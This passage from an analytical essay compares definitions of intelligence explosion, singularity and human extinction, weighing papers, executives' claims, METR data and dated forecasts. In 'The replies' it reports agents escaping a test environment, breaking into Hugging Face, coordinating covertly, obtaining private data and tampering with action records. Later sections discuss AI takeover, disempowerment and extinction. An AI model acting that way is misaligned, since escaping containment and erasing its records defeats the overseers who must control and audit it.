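Economic models of AI research usually measure something narrower still. They track growth in efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that no one has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. He considers the efficiency models a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

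In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas doubt that intelligence belongs to single systems and argue that it grows socially. They say an intelligence explosion is "already here" in the debates that take place inside reasoning models, in professionals who work jointly with AI, and in groups of AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate.

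They are right that a group can become more capable through better organisation while every member stays the same, and that a ranking of single systems would miss this. But they set no rate of progress that would count as an explosion, so it is hard to see what observation could show that one hadn't happened. Their claim that an explosion is already happening is also compatible with other people's forecasts of a future one, because the claims are about different events.

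### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will then grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until it is orders of magnitude greater than the average person's. He finds this claim so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could support it, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down.

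One objection to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The best example is computer chips, where the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

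Ideas can get much harder to find, as they did in that example, without preventing an explosion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If the chip researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have risen by a similar factor, but only an eighteenfold rise was needed to keep growth steady. Growth would therefore have accelerated. This comparison overstates the case for an explosion, because chip research also needs factories and money, which don't multiply along with the chips. The difficulty of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. By the end, each doubling took eighteen times as much effort as at the start, while the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 150,000.

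Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. He is right that one such step is enough to stop acceleration, but in this example the process can still become about ten times as fast before that happens.

Third, growth eventually runs into physical limits, such as energy supplies and the size of atoms. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis accept this and dispute only how far away the limits are. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence.

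Finally, Thorstad argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. For chess and Go the linear measure is the Elo rating, so Ord's point about scales largely answers him, but it is a weaker answer for weather prediction, where people care about the accuracy itself. Defenders also can't switch to whichever scale shows exponential growth without explaining what growth on that scale means. Thorstad notes that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

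Thorstad is most convincing about the lack of evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

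*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If that is right, a smaller or shorter speed-up could remain likely enough to matter even if Thorstad refuted a rise of many orders of magnitude.

### Measuring the pace instead

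Recent work defines the explosion by the speed of progress, which largely avoids the question of what intelligence is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

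The mechanism starts with a sudden increase in the number of researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) in a day, and AI systems use about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. Once AI systems can do expert work at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the 20 million estimate.

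Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the ratio λ/β from the economists' model of research. If r is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough artificial research to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study by Ho and Whitfill of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90 per cent range extends below 1, where progress would fade.

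To see how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate then rises in proportion to A^0.39, where A is the quality of the software and 0.39 is λ minus β. Every time A doubles, the growth rate rises by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Software is by then roughly 370 times as good as at the start, compared with 14 times at a steady pace.

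The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which is odd, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ exceeds β by only 0.1, it takes five years. With the original numbers, A becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold speed-up, and the equations break down.

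Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Past software improvements came while computing power was growing quickly, and some of them work well only at large scale, so r may be lower when computing power is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true figure could be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research labour from the number of people publishing papers in each area.

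Diminishing returns are only one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss, and r doesn't cover the other three:

- **Computing power and data.** AI researchers need computers to run experiments. The limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to sustain even today's progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can check the results, but biology may need slow experiments.
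- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In one theoretical model, an explosion can still happen if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. There is little evidence about which tasks will hold out.
- **Processes that take time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. By the end of the 17 months, software would have to double in quality about every two weeks. Either most improvements would have to come without a new training run, or each three-month run would have to bring a gain of about a hundredfold.

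The 17-month estimate therefore assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that nothing else interferes. Chan and colleagues present it that way, and call the overall evidence preliminary and mixed.

Defining the explosion by its pace is an improvement, since an observer can compare this year's progress with last year's without ranking minds. But it doesn't completely solve the problem of scale. Suppose that a capability score rises from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 16 in the next. The second year brought three years' worth of progress if steady progress means doubling every year, but fourteen years' worth if it means adding one point a year. Chan and colleagues find it "frustratingly" unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh doing the same tasks more efficiently against doing new ones.

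They also write that stating precisely when an explosion has happened is "tricky", and leave it to future work. One possible test is whether the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls fortyfold within three months, which is about two years' progress at the pace Chan and colleagues assume. This test would miss an explosion in which AI systems learned to do new things without needing less computing power to train, but forecasters could agree afterwards on whether it had been met.

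### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found them through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants.

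The participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways, and all but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. This is some evidence that the terms refer to one event, though the agreement may partly reflect the definition that interviewers read out when the term first came up. One researcher from an AI company still used "singularity" in the prediction-limit sense, describing it as "an event horizon" because he couldn't imagine what lay beyond it.

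The 25 researchers disagreed about how likely the event was. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path from gradual improvements to automated AI research, while more of the academics expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI.

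Both groups had explanations for the split. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail. An academic said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies seeking investment have reasons to exaggerate. Direct experience of the newest systems is an advantage, but it comes with these biases, so we can't tell from the split alone which side is right.

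The interviews also don't show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also used an AI system, Claude, to sort participants' positions for their charts. The interviews took place before AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI systems that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders might therefore learn of an explosion late. The researchers also saw a difficulty with "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster among them said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about. A resolution criterion has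 the same weakness, because a precise benchmark score is easy to check but may not capture the event people had in mind.

### Exponential, accelerating or super-exponential?

Field and colleagues read out a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", so capabilities grow exponentially. Under this definition, the process sustains itself without human intervention past a certain point. Chan and colleagues require a dramatic acceleration but allow people to remain involved. Ord focuses on growth that is faster than any exponential.

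The three can give different answers about the same future. In the table, a tenfold speed-up counts as turning years into months, and "super-exponential" has its strict meaning, a percentage growth rate that rises without limit.

| What happens | Field and colleagues' definition | Chan and colleagues' definition | Super-exponential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over all the research, and progress continues at today's steady percentage rate | Yes | No | No |
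| AI takes over all the research, and the pace rises tenfold in two years, then stays there | Yes | Yes | No, though it looks so during those two years |
| People still direct every round, but AI raises the pace tenfold in two years | No | Yes | No, though it looks so during those two years |
| AI takes over all the research, and the percentage growth rate doubles every 20 years without limit | Yes | Not for over 60 years | Yes |
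| AI takes over all the research, and the pace rises tenfold, then fades as ideas run out | No | Yes, if the fast period lasts long enough | No |

The first row matters most, because Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady. If "exponential" means growth at a constant percentage rate, AI may already have met that part of Field and colleagues' definition, and an explosion could begin as soon as the last researcher became unnecessary, even if progress did not speed up. Field and colleagues probably didn't intend this. They seem to be using "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast", because growth is faster than exponential if each round is faster than the last and brings at least as large a percentage gain.

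Thorstad traces the confusion to two ways of measuring growth. Exponential growth, such as a rise from 1 to 2 and then to 4, accelerates if we count the units gained but is steady if we count percentages. It can also be slow, since at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

In a note, Chan and colleagues add a condition that could affect the last row. A software-driven explosion needs "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to speed up progress without more human researchers or more computing power. People can stay, as in the third row, so long as the speed-up doesn't depend on adding more of them. But they don't specify in the note how long the acceleration has to continue, so a brief burst might or might not count.

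### Improving the parts and sustaining the whole

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. In every case, people set the goals and designed the tests. Klainerman argues that none of this comes close to showing a process that sustains itself and accelerates general intelligence.

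Klainerman compares the problem with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but a cell needs processes that keep one another going, and a reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. He also doubts that AI can supply the new ideas needed for continued progress. Present systems improve at goals that people give them, and he asks what goal could have led a machine to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major advances in AI that depend on new ideas.

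Chan and colleagues agree that an explosion of the kind they describe needs self-sustaining acceleration, and that AI's contribution to research hasn't reached the necessary level, though they think newer systems are probably close. But they report evidence that AI can do more than carry out instructions. An automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. In some situations, AI systems are also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Neither result is comparable to discovering calculus, but finding and judging ideas are among the tasks that Klainerman leaves to people.

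His comparison with chemistry is also weaker than it first appears. Chemists trying to create life have to start a process that isn't yet running, whereas an AI company already has a working research process and replaces people in it one task at a time. The parts of that process already keep one another going with human help, but nobody knows how much of that help the process can lose before it stalls.

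Research may always need some human work. Suppose a tenth of the work, such as choosing goals and judging results, always needs people and never gets faster, while AI does everything else almost instantly. The research would never sustain itself, so there would be no explosion as Field and colleagues define it, but it would go up to ten times as fast, and a decade of progress could take a year.

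## Whether the Singularity has begun, and what dated forecasts are dates of

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The two statements are consistent only if he meant different events.

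### Who says it has arrived

Elon Musk has announced the Singularity several times, placing humanity first at its edge, then inside it, and then at its beginning. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In February 2025 he posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", which the Washington Examiner took to mean the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence (*Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*). In January 2026, a week after the deadline in his 2024 prediction, LaPresse (2026) quoted him as saying that "we have entered the technological singularity". In February 2026 he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the Singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*).

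In his fullest written account, the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) explained that AI researchers use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman's evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that AI was helping people do AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

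Altman's essay says that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If he is right, the shape of the curve is no reason to say that the takeoff started in 2025. An exponential looks the same from every point on it, so someone in 1950 could have said that the takeoff had started then.

Altman also didn't use "event horizon" to mean a limit on prediction, since he forecast that AI would produce "novel insights" in 2026, that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Musk used it to mean a point of no return. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, used it to point out that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing anything unusual. If the comparison holds, the ordinariness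 of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's view. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

Altman made the July statement on the podcast Relentless, in an episode that Morse (2026), in *Sam Altman*, lists as "How to Start a Startup". He said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Three news organisations each described a different event when they explained his statement. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) said that AI had reached the point where it can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described the threshold as AI that surpasses humans, and Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* added that it becomes difficult to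 control.

In December, Altman was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong, so he evidently thinks it hasn't started. He also wanted governments to limit how far AI can surpass people, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future", which implies that they still can. The most charitable way to reconcile this with his July statement is that he meant the start of AI-assisted AI research in July and fully automated AI research in December, though he didn't say so.

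### The replies

A few days before the July podcast, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were each assigned cybersecurity tasks in isolation but coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other recent advances.

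Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in met only part of his definition. The models had escaped, but they were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson would also require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. That is a reasonable description of an independent machine, but an intelligence explosion wouldn't need one, because a company could tell its systems to build better systems.

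Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that "singularity" has a precise meaning, in which a system repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They say today's AI does neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so.

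This is correct, but it is a weak objection to Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine and needn't change itself. Their stronger point is that people still start every round of training and engineering. They also argue that AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, and that there is no single scale on which to compare the two. If they are right, the claim that AI has surpassed human intelligence is too unclear to be true or false, though their headline suggests it is false.

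The scientist Gary Marcus complains, as The Week reports, that none of the executives has defined the term. He also says that people could "perfectly well" switch AI off, and that the main reason they don't is greed. Their ability to switch it off counts against the claim that AI is already beyond human control, but it doesn't quite refute Musk's "point of no return". If people are always too greedy to switch AI off, they will never turn back even though they could. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus prefers the wording of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put humanity in the "foothills" of the Singularity. Marcus doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the Singularity, and is sure that it won't come this decade.

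Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says AI systems still can't keep learning as they work. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

### The evidence in December 2026

The best single measure of the pace of AI progress is probably METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's first report on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The pace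 has roughly doubled, whereas a tenfold speed-up over the original pace would mean a doubling every three weeks.

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI completed 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

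The 26 per cent figure is more informative, because writing code is only one part of research. Suppose that human working time limits the research, and that AI now does 26 per cent of the work without using any of that time. The same staff could then get through about 35 per cent more work, since 1/0.74 is about 1.35. A tenfold increase would require AI to do 90 per cent of the work. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks that people still direct, or smaller, if AI mostly does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, so this calculation could soon be out of date.

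OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that this counts how long the agents run, not how much research they get done. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises the figure as much as one that spends the night making a discovery. OpenAI also had more computing power over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the agents.

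AI's results in mathematics are easier to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a fluid obeying the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth external force. (This mathematical singularity has no connection with the growth of AI.) On 6 October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 has come true.

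The American economy is growing far more slowly than 20 per cent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for the Singularity. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and some of that growth came from companies' spending on AI infrastructure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

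The table applies each definition to these same facts.

| Event | Has it happened? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction limit: nobody can foresee anything | No | Altman's 2025 forecast about 2026 came true |
| Prediction limit: people understand new technology less well than they used to | Can't tell | Nobody has a measure of how well people understood earlier technology |
| Mathematical singularity | No | Every measured quantity is finite, including METR's 27 hours |
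| Historical break: growth of 20 per cent a year | No | US growth is 4.3 per cent |
| Historical break: human life changes irreversibly | Can't tell | Only later generations could confirm that nothing reversed it |
| Recursive self-improvement, with human help | Yes | AI writes most of Anthropic's code and does part of its research |
| Intelligence explosion: years of progress in months | No, on public evidence | The time horizon's doubling time has halved, not fallen tenfold |
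| Intelligence explosion: the process runs without people | No | People still choose the goals and check the results |
| Superintelligence | No | GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete |
| AI "surpasses human intelligence" | Can't tell | AI is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, with no agreed way to weigh them |

The only row with a "yes" is the least demanding one. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, so a feedback loop between a technology and its own development is not new, but AI now does a larger share of the work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) found that parts of the loop were emerging while people still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computers.

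We can be less sure that an intelligence explosion hasn't begun than that a mathematical singularity hasn't, because Chan and colleagues think newer AI systems are probably close to the level needed for an explosion. Even an ideal observer would need months to distinguish the start of an explosion from steady growth, so the public evidence might look much as it does now if one had started in October.

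The growth test could also miss a real transformation. Altman said in December that GDP "may go down" while people's quality of life improves greatly, because AI will make so many things cheap. If he is right, most diseases could be cured without growth having reached 20 per cent. Statisticians try to allow for falling prices when they calculate real output, but they struggle with entirely new products.

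As for the weaker prediction limit, some people who follow AI closely have recently been surprised, and Altman told his December interviewers that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. But difficulty in seeing three years ahead is hardly new. A confident forecast made in 2018 would probably have missed the pandemic two years later.

### What the forecasts are dates of

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the writer with the earliest forecast gave such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

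Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. On 27 November Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil defended much later dates.

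| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 per cent before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, by tentative extrapolation |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
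| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Kurzweil | AI reaches human-level intelligence | Around 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Humans and computers essentially merge | Around 2045 |

The forecasts, dated from 2027 to 2045, can be compatible because they are of different events. One person could believe that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027, match experts in every field by 2030, automate all work by 2040 and merge with people in 2045. Each event could reasonably take years to follow from the one before. Robots have to be built, for instance, and Axios notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

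Kurzweil's dates are the easiest to misread, because he reserves the word "Singularity" for the merger, which he expects in 2045. He expects human-level AI around 2029, only a year or two after the other forecasters' dates for similar events. Someone who compares his 2045 with the AI Futures Project's 2027 might wrongly conclude that he expects AI to progress slowly.

Some of the disagreement is real. The AI Futures Project and Erdil both gave a probability for AI that is better than human experts. Erdil gave 20 per cent for the 25 months to the end of 2028. Spread evenly, that is about 10 per cent by the end of 2027, whereas the AI Futures Project gives 35 to 65 per cent, about three to six times as much. The two events differ slightly, because Erdil's figure covers only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion and the AI Futures Project's covers any route.

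So the 13-year gap between "2027" and "2040" arises partly because the forecasts date different events and partly because they disagree about the speed of AI progress. To separate the two, either Erdil would have to give a median date for AI that can replace the best researchers, or the AI Futures Project would have to give one for full automation.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also applies only if no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place. This condition is reasonable, but it resembles Chalmers's "absent defeaters". If governments adopt the limits that Altman asked for in December and no such AI arrives in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A critic might fairly ask the forecasters to say now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.

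### Rules for deciding who was right

Forecasting websites have to deal with this problem because they score their users. On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally also decides the answer. If Altman had asked there whether the Singularity had begun, he might have answered yes in July and regretted it by December.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, usually writes more detailed rules. One of its best-known questions is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It asks about general AI, which would come before superintelligence on most accounts. A single system has to:

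- pass a two-hour conversation test, using text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine
- assemble a complicated model car from human-readable instructions, when equipped with suitable robotics
- score at least 75 per cent in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, on a large question-and-answer test
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

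These rules are far better than "AI surpasses human intelligence", but they leave large loopholes. A company could have a system that does all its AI research and never announce it. It could also announce the system without connecting it to a robot, or train it to admit that it is a machine, which would make it fail the conversation test. In each case, an intelligence explosion could be under way while the question remained unresolved. A system might also pass all four tests without speeding up AI research at all. The median forecast on this question is therefore a date for a public demonstration, and anyone who uses it as a date for the Singularity has to show how the two are connected.

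A rule about pace would track the intelligence explosion more closely. For example, a question might resolve as "yes" if METR's time horizon doubles at least every three weeks for three months, ten times the pace METR first reported. The system would not have to pass as human or build a model car. But the rule would count an acceleration that came from companies buying more computing power, without much help from AI, so it would also need evidence about the cause. It would also miss progress on anything METR doesn't test.

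METR's measurements might not keep up with the horizon's growth. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every three weeks, it would pass 500 hours within three months. To check that figure directly, METR would have to time skilled people on 500-hour tasks, each of which takes about three months of full-time work.

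## What counts as human extinction and what counts as succession

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to resolve the questions about it on forecasting websites. The forecasters would still have been right or wrong, provided that they had said what they meant by "human" and "extinct". In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means, even in work about the end of humanity.

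### Counting the survivors

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human extinction in strictly biological terms, as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would not meet this definition, because it would leave 80 million, about the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99 per cent would still leave 800,000. People live all over the world, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked every government and power grid would still need some way to kill the survivors. Civilisation can therefore collapse without humans going extinct, and something that killed everyone at once would cause extinction without a separate collapse.

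A species may be certain to die out long before it is extinct. If every survivor of a disaster were infertile, the last of them might live for another eighty or ninety years. Biologists call a species in this position functionally extinct. It is not yet extinct on the strict definition, so someone who predicts extinction by 2100 should say whether a living but infertile population in 2100 would make the prediction true.

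Species can also disappear by changing. *Homo sapiens* descends from an earlier human species through an unbroken chain of parents and children, and at no point did a mother belong to one species and her baby to the other. The earlier species is gone, but unlike the dodo, it left descendants. Biologists sometimes call this pseudoextinction. If "extinction" only means that no members of *Homo sapiens* are left, it includes a future in which people live long lives and raise healthy children while humanity gradually evolves into another species over half a million years.

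### Torres's kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres has done more than most to separate the meanings of the term. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions at least six kinds of extinction and defines three:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors to take its place.
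- Normative extinction: humans have successors, but the successors lack something that they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres applies these definitions to a well-known thought experiment in which people tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction, and it is also normative extinction because the AI does nothing except make paperclips. It isn't final extinction, because the AI counts as our successor.

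Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. Oddly, this means that killer AI, which many people think of first when they hear about extinction, doesn't count as *final* extinction. Taken literally, the definition would also make rats successors, and final extinction would be almost impossible. A better rule is that a successor has to take humanity's place, either as the main holder of power or by continuing civilisation. An AI that wiped us out to make paperclips would still be a successor under this rule, because it would hold the power, but rats would not.

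An observer could in principle establish terminal extinction by searching for people and finding none. Normative extinction also depends on which traits successors ought to have, and people disagree about these traits. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers consciousness, separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. A conscious hive mind would satisfy someone who required only consciousness, but not someone who required everything on Alexander's list.

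It may be impossible to check whether a being is conscious. Torres imagines a second world exactly like ours, except that its inhabitants feel nothing while they play music and write poetry. No test of behaviour could distinguish the two worlds, yet many of the people Torres criticises would say that the second is worthless.

Torres also discusses premature extinction in FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction*. Calling an extinction premature is another value judgement, because it implies a view about how long humanity should have lasted or what it should have achieved first.

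### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one of the three main types in his classification (EA Forum, *Human extinction*). The others are a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia from which they never escape.

Extinction and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". If so, ten billion healthy people who could never alter their biology might be living through one. Conversely, *Homo sapiens* might disappear after producing descendants who achieve everything people hoped for. This would be terminal extinction, but on Ord's definition it needn't be an existential catastrophe,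 because humanity would have fulfilled its potential.

People who agree that an extinction has happened can still disagree about how bad it is. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some people think only the process can be bad, because it involves suffering and early death, and nobody exists afterwards to be harmed. For them, an extinction in which everyone freely chose not to have children might not be bad. Others think the worst part is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years. For the same reason, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference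 between peace and the 99 per cent war.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, so it excludes extinction by definition. It needn't involve cruelty. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. The employee hoped it would be benevolent. He didn't want this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die.

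*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the ability to set goals as an essential part of control, which helps with borderline cases. People who ask machines for a cure for cancer and get one are still setting goals, even if they don't understand how the cure works. If the machines also decide what people will want next year, humans have lost control, even though everyone gets what they ask for.

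### Who inherits?

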